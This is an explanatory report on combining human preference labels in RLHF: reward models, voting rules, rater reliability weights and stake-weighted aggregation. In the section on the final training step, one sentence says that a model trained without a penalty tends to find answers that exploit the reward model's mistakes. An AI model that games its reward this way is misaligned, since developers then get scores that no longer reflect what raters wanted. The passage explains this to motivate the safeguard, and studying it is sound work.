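# Combining human preference labels when raters differ in reliability, effort is costly and raters may abstain

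## How preference labels are collected and combined

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of which outputs are better. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and reports which one is better. This report is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands of labels, train a second model to predict them, and then train the main model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers have used versions of this method to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

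Raters differ in skill, in values and in how closely they read, and careful labeling takes effort. Whoever runs the process must decide how much each rater's label counts, whether raters may abstain, and what happens to the pair being compared if they do. Voting theorists have studied versions of these questions since the eighteenth century, mostly for juries and electorates.

### From a pair of answers to a trained model

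RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and that developers have usually tuned on answers written by people. Good answers are slow to write, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single right answer to imitate. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) move on to preference labels because comparing two answers is easier. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. In it, models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, and the label records only that choice, not whether the fact or the warning decided it.

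The reward model turns such labels into scores. It is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number, r(A), for an answer A to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to labels:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the labels they collected as probable as possible under this formula.

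In the last step, the main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the main model towards high scores. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise the main model tends to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the main model directly on the labels without a separate reward model, but it still has to combine conflicting labels.

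Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the whole pipeline to general instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time, giving 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A few dozen people can evidently change a model's behavior a great deal, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to those people and to the researchers who instructed them, not to any broader "human values". Some developers now use a large language model instead of people to compare answers, as in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026).

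### The fit is already a voting rule

Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to pooled labels is itself an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's labels into one decision, because it gives each answer a single score however much the raters disagreed. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, so in practice the match is only approximate.

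Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other answers. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 70% and ranks first. A rater in the majority who understood this could help A by falsely reporting that C is better than B. If the whole majority did so, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues count this incentive to misreport as a weakness of RLHF. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, think it less pressing than in an election, because the number of possible answers is enormous and the output is a scoring function with no single winner. They seem right about a rater acting alone, who can hardly know which comparisons will matter, but a large group with a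 shared cause might be able to change the result.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to every training objective built on preference labels, arguing that each implies a rule for making collective decisions, whether or not the objective's designers chose that rule.

### Two models of a noisy rater

The Bradley–Terry formula allows for only one kind of noise, in which raters waver when two scores are close and almost never err when the scores are far apart. Real raters also make mistakes when the scores are far apart, because they press the wrong key or stop reading.

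The simplest way to account for differences in reliability is to give each rater a fixed reliability p, the probability that their label matches the correct answer. This assumes that each pair has a correct answer and that a rater is as likely to mislabel an obvious pair as a subtle one.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a different model, the careful-or-random rater. With probability η, the rater's carefulness, the rater really examines the pair; otherwise the label is a coin flip. If P is the chance that a careful rater chooses the first answer, the chance that this rater does so is

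ηP + (1−η)/2

This model does not require a correct answer. P can be the share of the whole population that prefers the first answer, with each careful rater drawn at random from that population. Suppose a rater judges carefully with probability η = 0.8 and otherwise guesses at random. On a pair where P = 0.95, the rater picks the first answer 86% of the time, and guessing accounts for the nine-point difference. On a pair where P = 0.5, careful and careless raters are equally likely to pick either answer, so their labels on that pair can't be used to tell them apart. If a correct answer exists and every careful rater finds it, the two models coincide, and the rater labels the pair correctly with probability p = (1+η)/2.

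Liu and colleagues assume that η is the same for every pair. This is convenient but probably false, because a tired rater is more tempted to guess on a long technical pair than on a short one. They also assume that unmonitored raters will start answering at random to save effort.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), one of the founding papers of RLHF, uses a version of the same idea. It assumes a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which amounts to η = 0.9, so the predicted probability of either choice never drops below 5%. Without that floor, a single mistaken label on a pair with very different scores would have a predicted probability near zero, and the fitting procedure would shrink the gap between the scores to account for it, even if the gap was correct.

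### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for pooling labels is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group chooses by majority vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Everyone votes, and each voter is independently right with the same probability, which is greater than one half. The probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches one (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

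If each rater is right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), independently of the others, then three raters are all right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises to 83.7% with five raters and 92.2% with eleven.

Two extra voters change a majority verdict only when the existing margin is one vote and both vote against it. If each voter is independently right with probability p, the two extra voters correct a verdict that is wrong by one vote with probability p² and overturn one that is right by one vote with probability (1−p)². Verdicts right by one vote and verdicts wrong by one vote occur in the ratio p to 1−p. Corrections and new errors therefore also occur in the ratio p to 1−p, so each added pair makes the group more accurate if p is above one half and less accurate if p is below it.

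Preference labelling fits all of these assumptions poorly. Unlike the South African question, a request for a condolence note has no correct answer, or at least none that all sensible readers would recognise. Liu and colleagues hold that preference data typically have no true label, because raters may legitimately prefer different things. Jury theorems require a correct answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats this reliance on facts about correctness as their central philosophical commitment.

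Violations of independence are harder to notice. Raters who never meet still read the same instructions and the same two answers, so anything misleading in them will mislead many raters at once. Dai and Fleisig mention that raters can favor long answers and flattering ones. Suppose such a feature misleads every rater on one pair in five, and all of them are right on the rest. Each rater then has a reliability of 0.8, and a majority vote of a thousand raters is no more reliable.

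Ouyang and colleagues gave applicants a screening test, which would have been pointless if all raters were equally good. The contractors who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair had a correct answer and all raters were equally reliable and independent, that figure would imply a reliability of about 0.84, since 0.84² + 0.16² is roughly 0.73. But perfectly careful raters drawn from a population that splits 84 to 16 on every pair would agree just as often, so we cannot tell from the agreement rate alone whether raters disagree because of error or because their tastes differ.

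Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. So these raters shared most of their tastes, but they were contractors who had all passed the same test, which makes them a poor sample for finding differences in taste.

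The assumption that everyone votes is the furthest from practice. Each rater sees only a small fraction of the pairs, and only a small fraction of the raters see any given pair. Dai and Fleisig point out that there is no guarantee about which raters see which pairs. In the training data of *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about what AI assistants should keep private, between two and six raters judged each prompt, with a median of two. Two independent raters of reliability 0.7 will disagree 42% of the time, which leaves no majority. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the sources of labels for a number of preference benchmarks. Several use a majority vote, but others use one person's label.

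The reward model pools labels across pairs of answers. A label on one pair changes the scores of similar answers to other prompts, including answers that no rater has seen. Errors that are independent from pair to pair partly cancel, but the model learns errors that raters share as if they were preferences.

### What a rater may answer

The formulas above assume that raters always label one answer as better. Whether they can give any other response depends on the interface. In the interface that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, raters compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The interface is dated, but it is a useful first example because it separated two responses that later interfaces often merge or omit.

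A rater could prefer the left clip or the right one, press "tie", or press "can't tell". A tie is a judgment that the two clips are about equally good, whereas "can't tell" is an abstention. For a simulated pendulum, raters were told to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen over in both clips, and many cases of "can't tell", where it had swung out of view.

| Response | What the researchers did with it | Effect on the reward model |
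|---|---|---|
| One clip is better | Gave that clip the whole label | Pushes its score above the other |
| Tie | Gave each clip half the label | Pulls the two scores together |
| Can't tell | Left the pair out of the data | None; other pairs determine both scores |

The instructions for the Atari games allowed raters to abstain by answering "can't tell", but discouraged it unless they were truly confused. Raters took three to five seconds on an average pair, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Reading two long answers and checking their claims takes more effort.

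Later studies differ in the responses they allow. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to skip inputs where the task was very unclear. *PAWS* (2026), which returns to videos of robots, required ten raters to name one video as better, with no option for a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) offered five points, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", but no option for "cannot compare". Ten of its participants judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found the "slightly better" labels so inconsistent that they tested their models only on the "much better" ones, but they made that decision after raters had already spent effort on the weaker labels.

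Opinions differ on three design choices: how to weight raters, whether to let them abstain, and which outcome stands by default when labels are missing, few or evenly split. If raters differ in reliability and the rest of Condorcet's assumptions hold, the best rule gives each rater a weight of ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the rater is correct. A rater who is right 90% of the time then counts for about two and a half times as much as one who is right 70% of the time. If raters differ in values, it is much less clear why anyone's label should count for more. Letting raters abstain may remove guesses from the data, or it may let them avoid the effort of judging hard pairs, where a careful label is most useful. A legislature without a majority keeps the existing law, but a reward model has no such default. When Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that nobody could judge,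 the scores of those clips depended on what the model had learned from the rest.

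## Weighting raters by reliability

### A label as a measurement

On one view of preference labels, one answer in each pair is better, and each label is a measurement of which one it is. Developers should then give more weight to more accurate raters, just as someone with three thermometers would give more weight to the one they know is far more accurate than the others.

Developers who screen raters already weight them by reliability, though coarsely. The hiring test for InstructGPT in effect gave every applicant a weight of one or zero, so someone who barely passed counted as much as the best contractor, while someone who barely failed was excluded. Graded weights would use the same information without the jump from zero to one at the pass mark.

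The argument for weighting raters is especially strong when each pair gets only a few labels. A majority vote makes up for poor raters by using many raters, but the median prompt in *PrivacyAlign* had only two. Suppose one of two raters is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. They disagree on 42% of pairs. If a coin flip settles these disagreements, the final label is right 75% of the time, the average of the two raters' accuracies. Following the better rater whenever they disagree raises this to 90%.

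If labels are measurements, giving raters unequal weights does not obviously wrong anyone. Developers pay raters to find the better answer, and most of the model's future users are not raters. A label that a tired rater chose at random reflects nobody's interests, so there is little reason to give it equal weight.

### Deriving the log-odds weight

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that the best weight for a rater of reliability p is ln(p/(1−p)). Berend and Kontorovich (2018) restate the result in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. They assume that rater i is right with a known probability pᵢ, that raters err independently, and that the two answers are equally likely to be the better one before anyone labels the pair.

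Suppose the labels for answers A and B have come in. If A is better, everyone who chose A is right and everyone who chose B is wrong. Because the errors are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(labels if A is better) = ∏(chose A) pᵢ × ∏(chose B) (1 − pᵢ)

If B is better, the same people are wrong and right the other way round:

P(labels if B is better) = ∏(chose A) (1 − pᵢ) × ∏(chose B) pᵢ

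Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the labels favor A:

ratio = ∏(chose A) pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) ÷ ∏(chose B) pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)

Since A and B started out equally likely, Bayes' theorem makes this ratio equal to the odds that A is better, given the labels. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

ln(odds of A) = Σ(chose A) ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) − Σ(chose B) ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

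If the total is positive, A is more likely to be the better answer, and if it is negative, B is. This is a vote in which each rater has weight ln(p/(1−p)). No other rule is right more often, because this one picks the answer more likely to be correct for every possible set of labels. If one answer had been more likely from the start, the formula would include a constant that shifts the threshold in that answer's favor.

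A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. A rater who is right 20% of the time gets −1.39, so the rule counts their vote for A as evidence for B. In *Distributed Weighting of Experts*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) point out that negative weights are awkward in a vote, since anyone who knew their weight was negative could vote the other way.

Suppose one rater has reliability 0.9 and four have reliability 0.6. If careful raters always find the correct answer, the strong rater examines 80% of the pairs, the weak raters examine 20% each, and all five guess on the rest. A simple majority is right when the strong rater and at least two weak raters are right (0.9 × 0.821), or when the strong rater is wrong but at least three weak raters are right (0.1 × 0.475). The group is therefore right 78.6% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong rater alone.

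The log-odds weights are ln 9 = 2.20 for the strong rater and ln 1.5 = 0.405 for each weak one. The four weak raters have a combined weight of 1.62, so they can't outvote the strong rater even when they all agree. The optimal rule therefore follows the strong rater on every pair and is right 90% of the time. Six weak raters would have a combined weight of 2.43 and could outvote the strong rater, but only if they all agreed. That seldom happens, so a group of one strong and six weak raters is right only 90.1% of the time.

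The weights do not have to be exact. Even if they were so far off that the four weak raters could outvote the strong one when unanimous, accuracy would drop only to 89.0%. Abramowitz and Mattei consider a nearly identical group, in which one of the weak raters has an accuracy of 0.7 instead. Equal weights give 82% accuracy and log-odds weights give 90%. They then set the weights by how often each rater agrees with a hypothetical judge who is right only 60% of the time. The resulting weights are far too small and slightly out of proportion, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time.

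Weighting raters by reliability also often brings little gain. Abramowitz and Mattei cite simulations by Eyal Baharad and others in which optimal weights did not do much better than equal ones when reliabilities came from a bell-shaped distribution. The advantage depended on how widely reliability varied. A developer can probably ignore the formula if all the raters have reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.8, but not if they include a few experts and many people who barely read the answers.

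### Estimating reliability without known answers

Developers usually measure a rater's reliability by mixing in test questions whose answers they already know. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the default on many crowdsourcing platforms, but notes that such questions are costly and that many projects have none. For open-ended prompts, someone would first have to decide which answer counts as correct.

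Agreement between raters can take the place of test questions. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they err independently and their reliabilities are p₁ and p₂, their rate of agreement a₁₂ satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Two raters' rate of agreement isn't enough to determine both their reliabilities, but with three raters there are three rates from which to estimate three reliabilities. Suppose the first and second raters agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%. Reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 fit these rates, but so do 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which would mean that every rater tends to choose the worse answer. The labels alone can't distinguish these two solutions, so the method requires assuming that raters mostly do better than chance. The three raters need not all judge the same pair of answers, as long as any two of them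 have judged enough pairs in common.

Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for larger groups in 1979. It uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each rater's reliability. A simple start is to treat the majority label on each pair as correct and score every rater against it.

The expectation step holds the reliabilities fixed and calculates how likely each answer in a pair is to be the better one. Suppose three raters have estimated reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the first chose A while the other two chose B. The first rater's odds of being right are 9 to 1. The others' odds are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, which multiply to 6 to 1. The odds for A are therefore 9 to 6, so A is the better answer with probability 0.6, even though most of the raters chose B.

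The maximisation step holds these probabilities fixed and re-estimates each rater's reliability. On this pair, the first rater's label counts as 0.6 of a correct label, and each of the other raters' labels counts as 0.4. A rater's new reliability is the average of these values over all the pairs they labeled. The method repeats the expectation step with the new reliabilities, then the maximisation step, until the estimates settle. No round makes the observed labels less probable under the model, but the method can settle on estimates that are better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

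The full version replaces each rater's single reliability with a table of how often the rater gives each answer in each true state. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate such a table for three states: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. Unlike a single number, the table can describe a rater who chooses "tie" to avoid committing.

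Meir, Amir and colleagues (2019), in *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity*, found a simpler method that needs no repeated estimation. It measures each rater's average distance from all the others and gives more weight to those who are closer. For labels with two options, the distance between two raters is the share of pairs on which they disagree. The method also works for rankings, numbers and any other response for which someone can define a distance. Meir and colleagues named their main theorem after the opening line of *Anna Karenina*, because good raters resemble one another while each bad rater errs in a different way. For squared distances, it states that

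expected distance from the others = f + μ − 2⟨b, b̄⟩

Here f is the rater's expected distance from the truth, μ is the average of f over all raters, b is the rater's bias (the average direction of their errors), and b̄ is the average bias of the population. If the population's errors cancel out, the last term is zero, and a rater's distance from the others rises by the same amount as their distance from the truth.

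The last term also shows how the method fails. A rater biased in the same direction as the others is closer to them without being more accurate, and a group that submits similar labels can exploit this. Suppose six careful raters of reliability 0.8 work alongside four people who copy one person's coin flips. A careful rater disagrees with each other careful rater on 32% of pairs and with each copier on 50%, an average of 40% across the other nine raters. A copier never disagrees with the other three copiers and disagrees with each careful rater half the time, an average of 33%, so the method rates the copiers as more reliable than the careful raters.

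Dawid and Skene's method does no better here. It assumes that raters err independently, and under that assumption the labels are more probable if the four copiers are always right and the six careful raters are guessing than under their true reliabilities. Meir and colleagues mention other methods that analyse how raters' labels vary together and can sometimes detect such a cartel. Without any assumptions about bias, their own theorem guarantees only that their method will, on average, rank a good rater above a bad one if the good rater's error is below the group's mean and the bad rater's is more than nine times the mean.

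### How wrong can a weighted vote be?

Berend and Kontorovich asked how quickly the error of a weighted vote shrinks as a group improves. When the reliabilities are known, the answer depends on one number, which they call the committee potential:

Φ = Σ (pᵢ − ½) ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The optimal rule errs with probability at most exp(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4[1 + exp(2Φ + 4√Φ)]), where Φ is the raters' total potential. A rater who is right 90% of the time adds 0.88 to Φ and one who is right 60% of the time adds 0.04, so it takes about 22 of the weaker raters to match the stronger one.

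For the group of one strong and four weak raters, Φ is 1.04, so the bounds place the error between 0.2% and 59%. The actual error is 10%. For groups this small, the bounds help little and the exact error is easy to calculate. The bounds become informative as groups grow. For a hundred raters of reliability 0.7, Φ is 16.9, which caps the error at 0.02%.

With estimated reliabilities the guarantees are much weaker. Suppose each rater answers m test questions and gets k of them right. Berend and Kontorovich note that no rule is best for every possible set of true reliabilities, so they analyse several. When m is small, they weight each rater by k/m − ½. For n raters, the error is then at most

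exp(−(8/n) × (Σ (pᵢ − ½)²)²)

This bound holds even with a single test question per rater, but for the hundred raters of reliability 0.7 it limits the error to 28% instead of 0.02%.

When m is large, the natural choice is to use k/m as the true reliability in the log-odds formula. The bound for this rule approaches the one for known reliabilities, but only after a lot of testing. To guarantee with 99% confidence that all hundred weights are within 0.1 of their true values, the paper's condition requires about 50,000 test questions per rater. A second guarantee relies only on the observed test scores, and the procedure makes no decision when those scores are too weak. For five raters with 10,000 test questions each, this guarantee limits the chance of deciding wrongly to 5%.

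A Bayesian version starts from a prior belief about reliability, expressed as α imaginary correct answers and β imaginary wrong ones. A rater who gets k of m answers right then has a weight of ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)). With α and β both equal to 1, a rater who gets ten out of ten has a weight of 2.40. Under the plain formula, the weight would be infinite and this rater would overrule everyone else. If the prior is right, no rule has a lower error on average, although Berend and Kontorovich could not work out how large that error is.

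The simulations are more encouraging than the proofs. They used five raters and averaged results over 100,000 trials. One experiment used reliabilities chosen to make the simple k/m − ½ weights perform as badly as possible against the optimum. The plain log-odds formula overtook every other estimated rule after about 13 test questions per rater. Another experiment drew reliabilities at random between zero and one. In that one, the Bayesian rule was always best, and the plain formula needed about 60 questions to overtake the simple weights. Most budgets allow a few dozen test questions per rater, so a developer who can write them has little reason to worry about the worst-case figures.

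### Reliability inside preference training

These methods treat each pair separately, but a reward model learns from all raters' labels on all pairs at once. Checking each rater's labels against the model's scores makes it possible to compare two raters who never saw the same pair.

Researchers have put reliability into the Bradley–Terry formula in two ways. In the first, a rater reports the model's preferred label with probability p and the reverse otherwise. If P is the Bradley–Terry probability that A wins, the rater chooses A with probability pP + (1−p)(1−P). Setting p = (1+η)/2 turns this into the formula for the careful-or-random rater. The second way multiplies the difference in scores by a number β for each rater:

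P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

The first formula suits raters who click without reading, and the second suits raters who read but can't see fine differences. Under the first, a rater with p = 0.9 chooses A 86% of the time when A leads by three points, and never more than 90% of the time, however large the lead. Under the second, a rater with β = 0.5 chooses A 82% of the time at a three-point lead but 95% of the time at a six-point lead.

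*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the first formula and runs expectation–maximisation while the language model trains. Suppose a rater's estimated reliability is 0.7. If the current model gives the rater's chosen answer a 90% chance of being better, the probability that the label is correct is (0.7 × 0.9)/(0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), or about 95%. If the model gives that answer only a 10% chance, the probability drops to 21%, and training pushes mostly towards the answer the rater rejected. The model's current preferences therefore affect how its own training labels are weighted. Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers the raters' true reliabilities if the model already matches the true preferences perfectly, which is a strong assumption for a model still in training.

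They added the method to four training algorithms, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), and tested models with about seven and eight billion parameters. Win rates rose by up to 7.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's. They also report gains on MultiPref, a dataset in which several real raters labeled each pair.

Huang and colleagues estimate rater reliability before training. They run Dawid and Skene's method on the labels, keep the most probable label for each pair, and drop pairs whose most probable state is a tie. During training, they give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The agreement score is 1 when five equally reliable raters all agree and 0.03 when they split three to two. They rescale this score so that an evenly split pair still gets at least half weight.

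Shejole and colleagues use the second formula and estimate the scores and every rater's β together. Each round first updates the β values, giving higher ones to raters whose choices agree with the current scores. It then updates the scores, giving little weight to labels from raters with a β near zero. A rater with a β of −1 reliably reverses the true preference.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to simulated robots, where a neural network scores short sequences of behavior. The method uses the labels of raters with positive coefficients, ignores those of raters with coefficients near zero and reverses those of raters with negative coefficients. Once reversed, the labels of a rater who is consistently wrong are as informative as those of a rater who is consistently right, whereas filtering would discard them.

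| Method | Raters | Baselines | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Real: 227 in MultiPref, plus HelpSteer2, which does not identify its raters | DPO and two related algorithms, SimPO and IPO, trained on equally weighted votes | 32 of 36 benchmark scores rose, 15 of them significantly |
| Shejole and colleagues | Real: 4,091 judging faces and 624 judging texts; added spammers were simulated | Plain Bradley–Terry and six other methods | Accuracy rose from 79.0% to 79.2% on faces and from 68.0% to 69.6% on texts |
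| Hosseini and colleagues | All simulated | PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, and two methods that handle noisy labels one by one (RIME and MCP) | With one hostile rater in four, about 85% success on one robot task, roughly double the best baseline |

The experiments of Huang and colleagues come closest to the way developers train chatbots, and their results are positive but uneven. With DPO on MultiPref, reliability weighting raised the win rate of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the benchmark Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%. Ten of the 15 significant gains came with SimPO, which performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without weighting. Unweighted SimPO training on that dataset cut the Llama model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.6% to 12.3%. With weighting, the rate was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

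It is also unclear how much of the gain came from knowing who was reliable. The method classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting, so it trained on fewer disputed pairs. To test whether this explained the gain, Huang and colleagues trained a model on equally weighted votes after removing the pairs raters had said they were least confident about. The model scored 45.2% on Arena-Hard, achieving about half of the improvement, but the other two scores barely improved. No one knows the correct label for these pairs, if there is one, so the experiment can't show that the labels the method discounted were mistakes. They could have come from careful raters with unusual tastes, whose reliability scores would have been just as low.

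Shejole and colleagues use two datasets that have correct answers. One asks which of two people in photographs is older, and the other asks which of two texts is harder to read. The gains are small, and on the reading task an older method, CrowdBT, did slightly better, with 70.0%. But the face dataset already excluded raters who had failed easy questions, which left little for a reliability model to correct. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers until they made up 44% of all raters, the methods that estimate reliability did far better than plain Bradley–Terry. These spammers clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately reversed their labels. Weighting evidently helps a great deal against crude cheating, but this experiment doesn't measure how common such cheating is among real raters or how well the method handles subtler carelessness.

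Flipping a rater's labels is the riskiest of the three responses because the model has two mirror-image solutions, and training must find the right one. Reversing all the scores and coefficients turns one solution into the other without changing any predicted label. Hosseini and colleagues start all scores at zero and trust all raters equally, so the first training steps follow the majority. With three reliable raters and one hostile one, the method found the right solution in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three hostile ones, it found the wrong solution every time and reversed the reliable rater's labels. When the scores started at large random values instead, the method succeeded in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable raters out of four.

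If the majority is reliable, a hostile rater can be more useful than a careless one. On a simulated walking task with 500 labels, a group of two reliable raters, two random ones and one hostile one reached a score of 533. Replacing the hostile rater with a third random one lowered the score to 263. The hostile raters in these tasks reversed every preference, but in a separate test with raters who were hostile only part of the time, the method mostly learned to ignore them. Real people who misread an instruction may reverse only some kinds of pairs, and no experiment here used real raters who did so.

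### Shared errors and uneven expertise

Berend and Kontorovich call independence the only truly restrictive assumption behind the log-odds rule. Suppose the six weak raters who outvoted the strong one all chose the longer answer because it was longer. Six independent labels would have favored that answer by 1.5⁶, or 11.4 to 1, which outweighs the strong rater's 9 to 1 for the other answer. But if one shared impression produced all six labels, they count as a single label and favor the longer answer by only 1.5 to 1, so the strong rater's choice should have won.

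This objection to the formula is serious, but it doesn't justify returning to equal weights. A simple majority would count the same six labels as six votes to one and make the same mistake more readily. Shared errors do more damage when a method estimates reliability from agreement, because raters who make the same mistake then gain weight for agreeing with each other. Test questions avoid this problem if some include a long answer that is clearly worse, since raters who judge by length will fail them and receive less weight, though the remaining errors will still be correlated.

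Another remedy is to model the shared cause. Shejole and colleagues tested FactorBT, which assumes that a rater sometimes judges the items and sometimes responds to a known distraction, such as which side of the screen an item is on. It was 79.2% accurate on the face data and 69.5% on the reading data, about the same as methods that only estimate reliability. FactorBT can correct only for distractions that someone has listed.

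Reliability also varies by subject. Suppose a rater is right 95% of the time on medical questions and 55% of the time on poems, and sees equal numbers of both. The average is 75%, which gives a weight of 1.10. The correct weights are 2.94 for medicine and 0.20 for poetry, so a single weight counts this rater far too little on medicine and far too much on poetry. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their single coefficient. They cite work by Pavel Czempin and others in which a rater's coefficient depends on what the rater is judging, although that work selects its models using a set of trusted labels.

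Estimating a separate reliability for each rater in every subject quickly leaves too few labels per estimate. The raters in the face dataset made about 61 comparisons each, and those in the reading dataset about 19. Even if all the correct answers were known, an estimate based on 61 labels from a rater who is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about five percentage points. If those labels were split evenly among ten subjects, the standard error for each subject would be about 16 points. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single reliability per rater, since most of the raters with extremely low estimates had labeled very few pairs.

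The Bayesian weight allows a compromise, which is to start from the rater's overall record and adjust the estimate for each subject as evidence comes in. Suppose a developer treats an overall record of 75% as ten imaginary answers, 7.5 right and 2.5 wrong. If the rater then gets six out of six medical questions right, the weight for medicine rises from 1.10 to ln(13.5/2.5), or 1.69. This is still well below 2.94, but six correct answers are not enough to tell a medical expert from a fairly good rater who was lucky.

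## Weighting raters equally, or by what is at stake for them

### A label as a claim

Log-odds weights make sense when one answer in each pair is correct. But many labels are about how blunt a model should be, which risks it should mention, or similar questions on which people can disagree without anyone being mistaken. On a rival view, such a label is a claim about how the model should behave, and it should not be weighted by the rater's accuracy.

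In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) defend a version of this view. They accept that statistical fitting suits raters who are estimating the same truth. But when raters' values differ, Ge, Halpern and colleagues would judge an aggregation rule by axioms, properties that any reasonable rule should have.

Elections give each citizen one vote, however well informed they are, partly because people usually know their own interests better than anyone else, and partly because whoever wrote a test of competence could write it to suit themselves. Both reasons also apply to preference labels. If a developer writes a test question about how blunt an answer should be, the answer key reflects the developer's own taste, and a rater who fails has only shown that they don't share it.

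This argument supports equal weights if everyone has about the same amount at stake. When stakes are very unequal, equal weights let a large group avoid a small nuisance even if that greatly harms a few people.

### Weights that follow stakes

Suppose that rater i gains sᵢ on average when the model gives the answer they prefer instead of the other one. The developer sees only which answer each rater chose. If one rater's label reveals nothing about another's interests, the expected advantage of A over B in total welfare is

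Σ(chose A) sᵢ − Σ(chose B) sᵢ

Choosing A whenever this is positive maximises expected welfare, so each rater's weight should be proportional to their expected stake.

Azrieli and Kim (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, studied votes between two options when voters' interests are independent and no money changes hands. They proved that, among the rules that give nobody a reason to lie, a majority vote weighted by each voter's expected stakes has the highest expected welfare. The weights have to use expected stakes because everyone would exaggerate if the weights depended on what raters claimed to have at stake. With fixed weights, a rater controls only which answer their weight supports. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, derived a similar rule for a union of states whose representatives vote on their citizens' behalf. Their rule keeps the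 status quo unless the weighted votes for change reach a threshold.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose that including a paragraph about the grant makes 80 high-income raters each lose one unit of welfare and 20 low-income raters each gain ten. If all votes count equally, the raters reject the paragraph by 80 to 20. If votes are weighted by stakes, they keep it by 200 to 80, which raises total welfare by 120 units. Including the paragraph raises total welfare as long as each low-income rater gains more than four units.

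Log-odds weights would not save the paragraph. If all the raters know their own interests equally well, they get equal weights and the vote is still 80 to 20. Estimating reliability from agreement would make things worse, because the low-income raters would look unreliable on the questions where they have the most to lose.

Reliability still matters when a label expresses an interest. Suppose a rater's label matches their own interest with probability p, and either answer was equally likely to suit them. Following the label then gains the rater s with probability p and loses them s otherwise, for an expected gain of

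sp − s(1 − p) = s(2p − 1)

For the careful-or-random rater, 2p − 1 equals η, so the best weight is simply the rater's stake times their carefulness.

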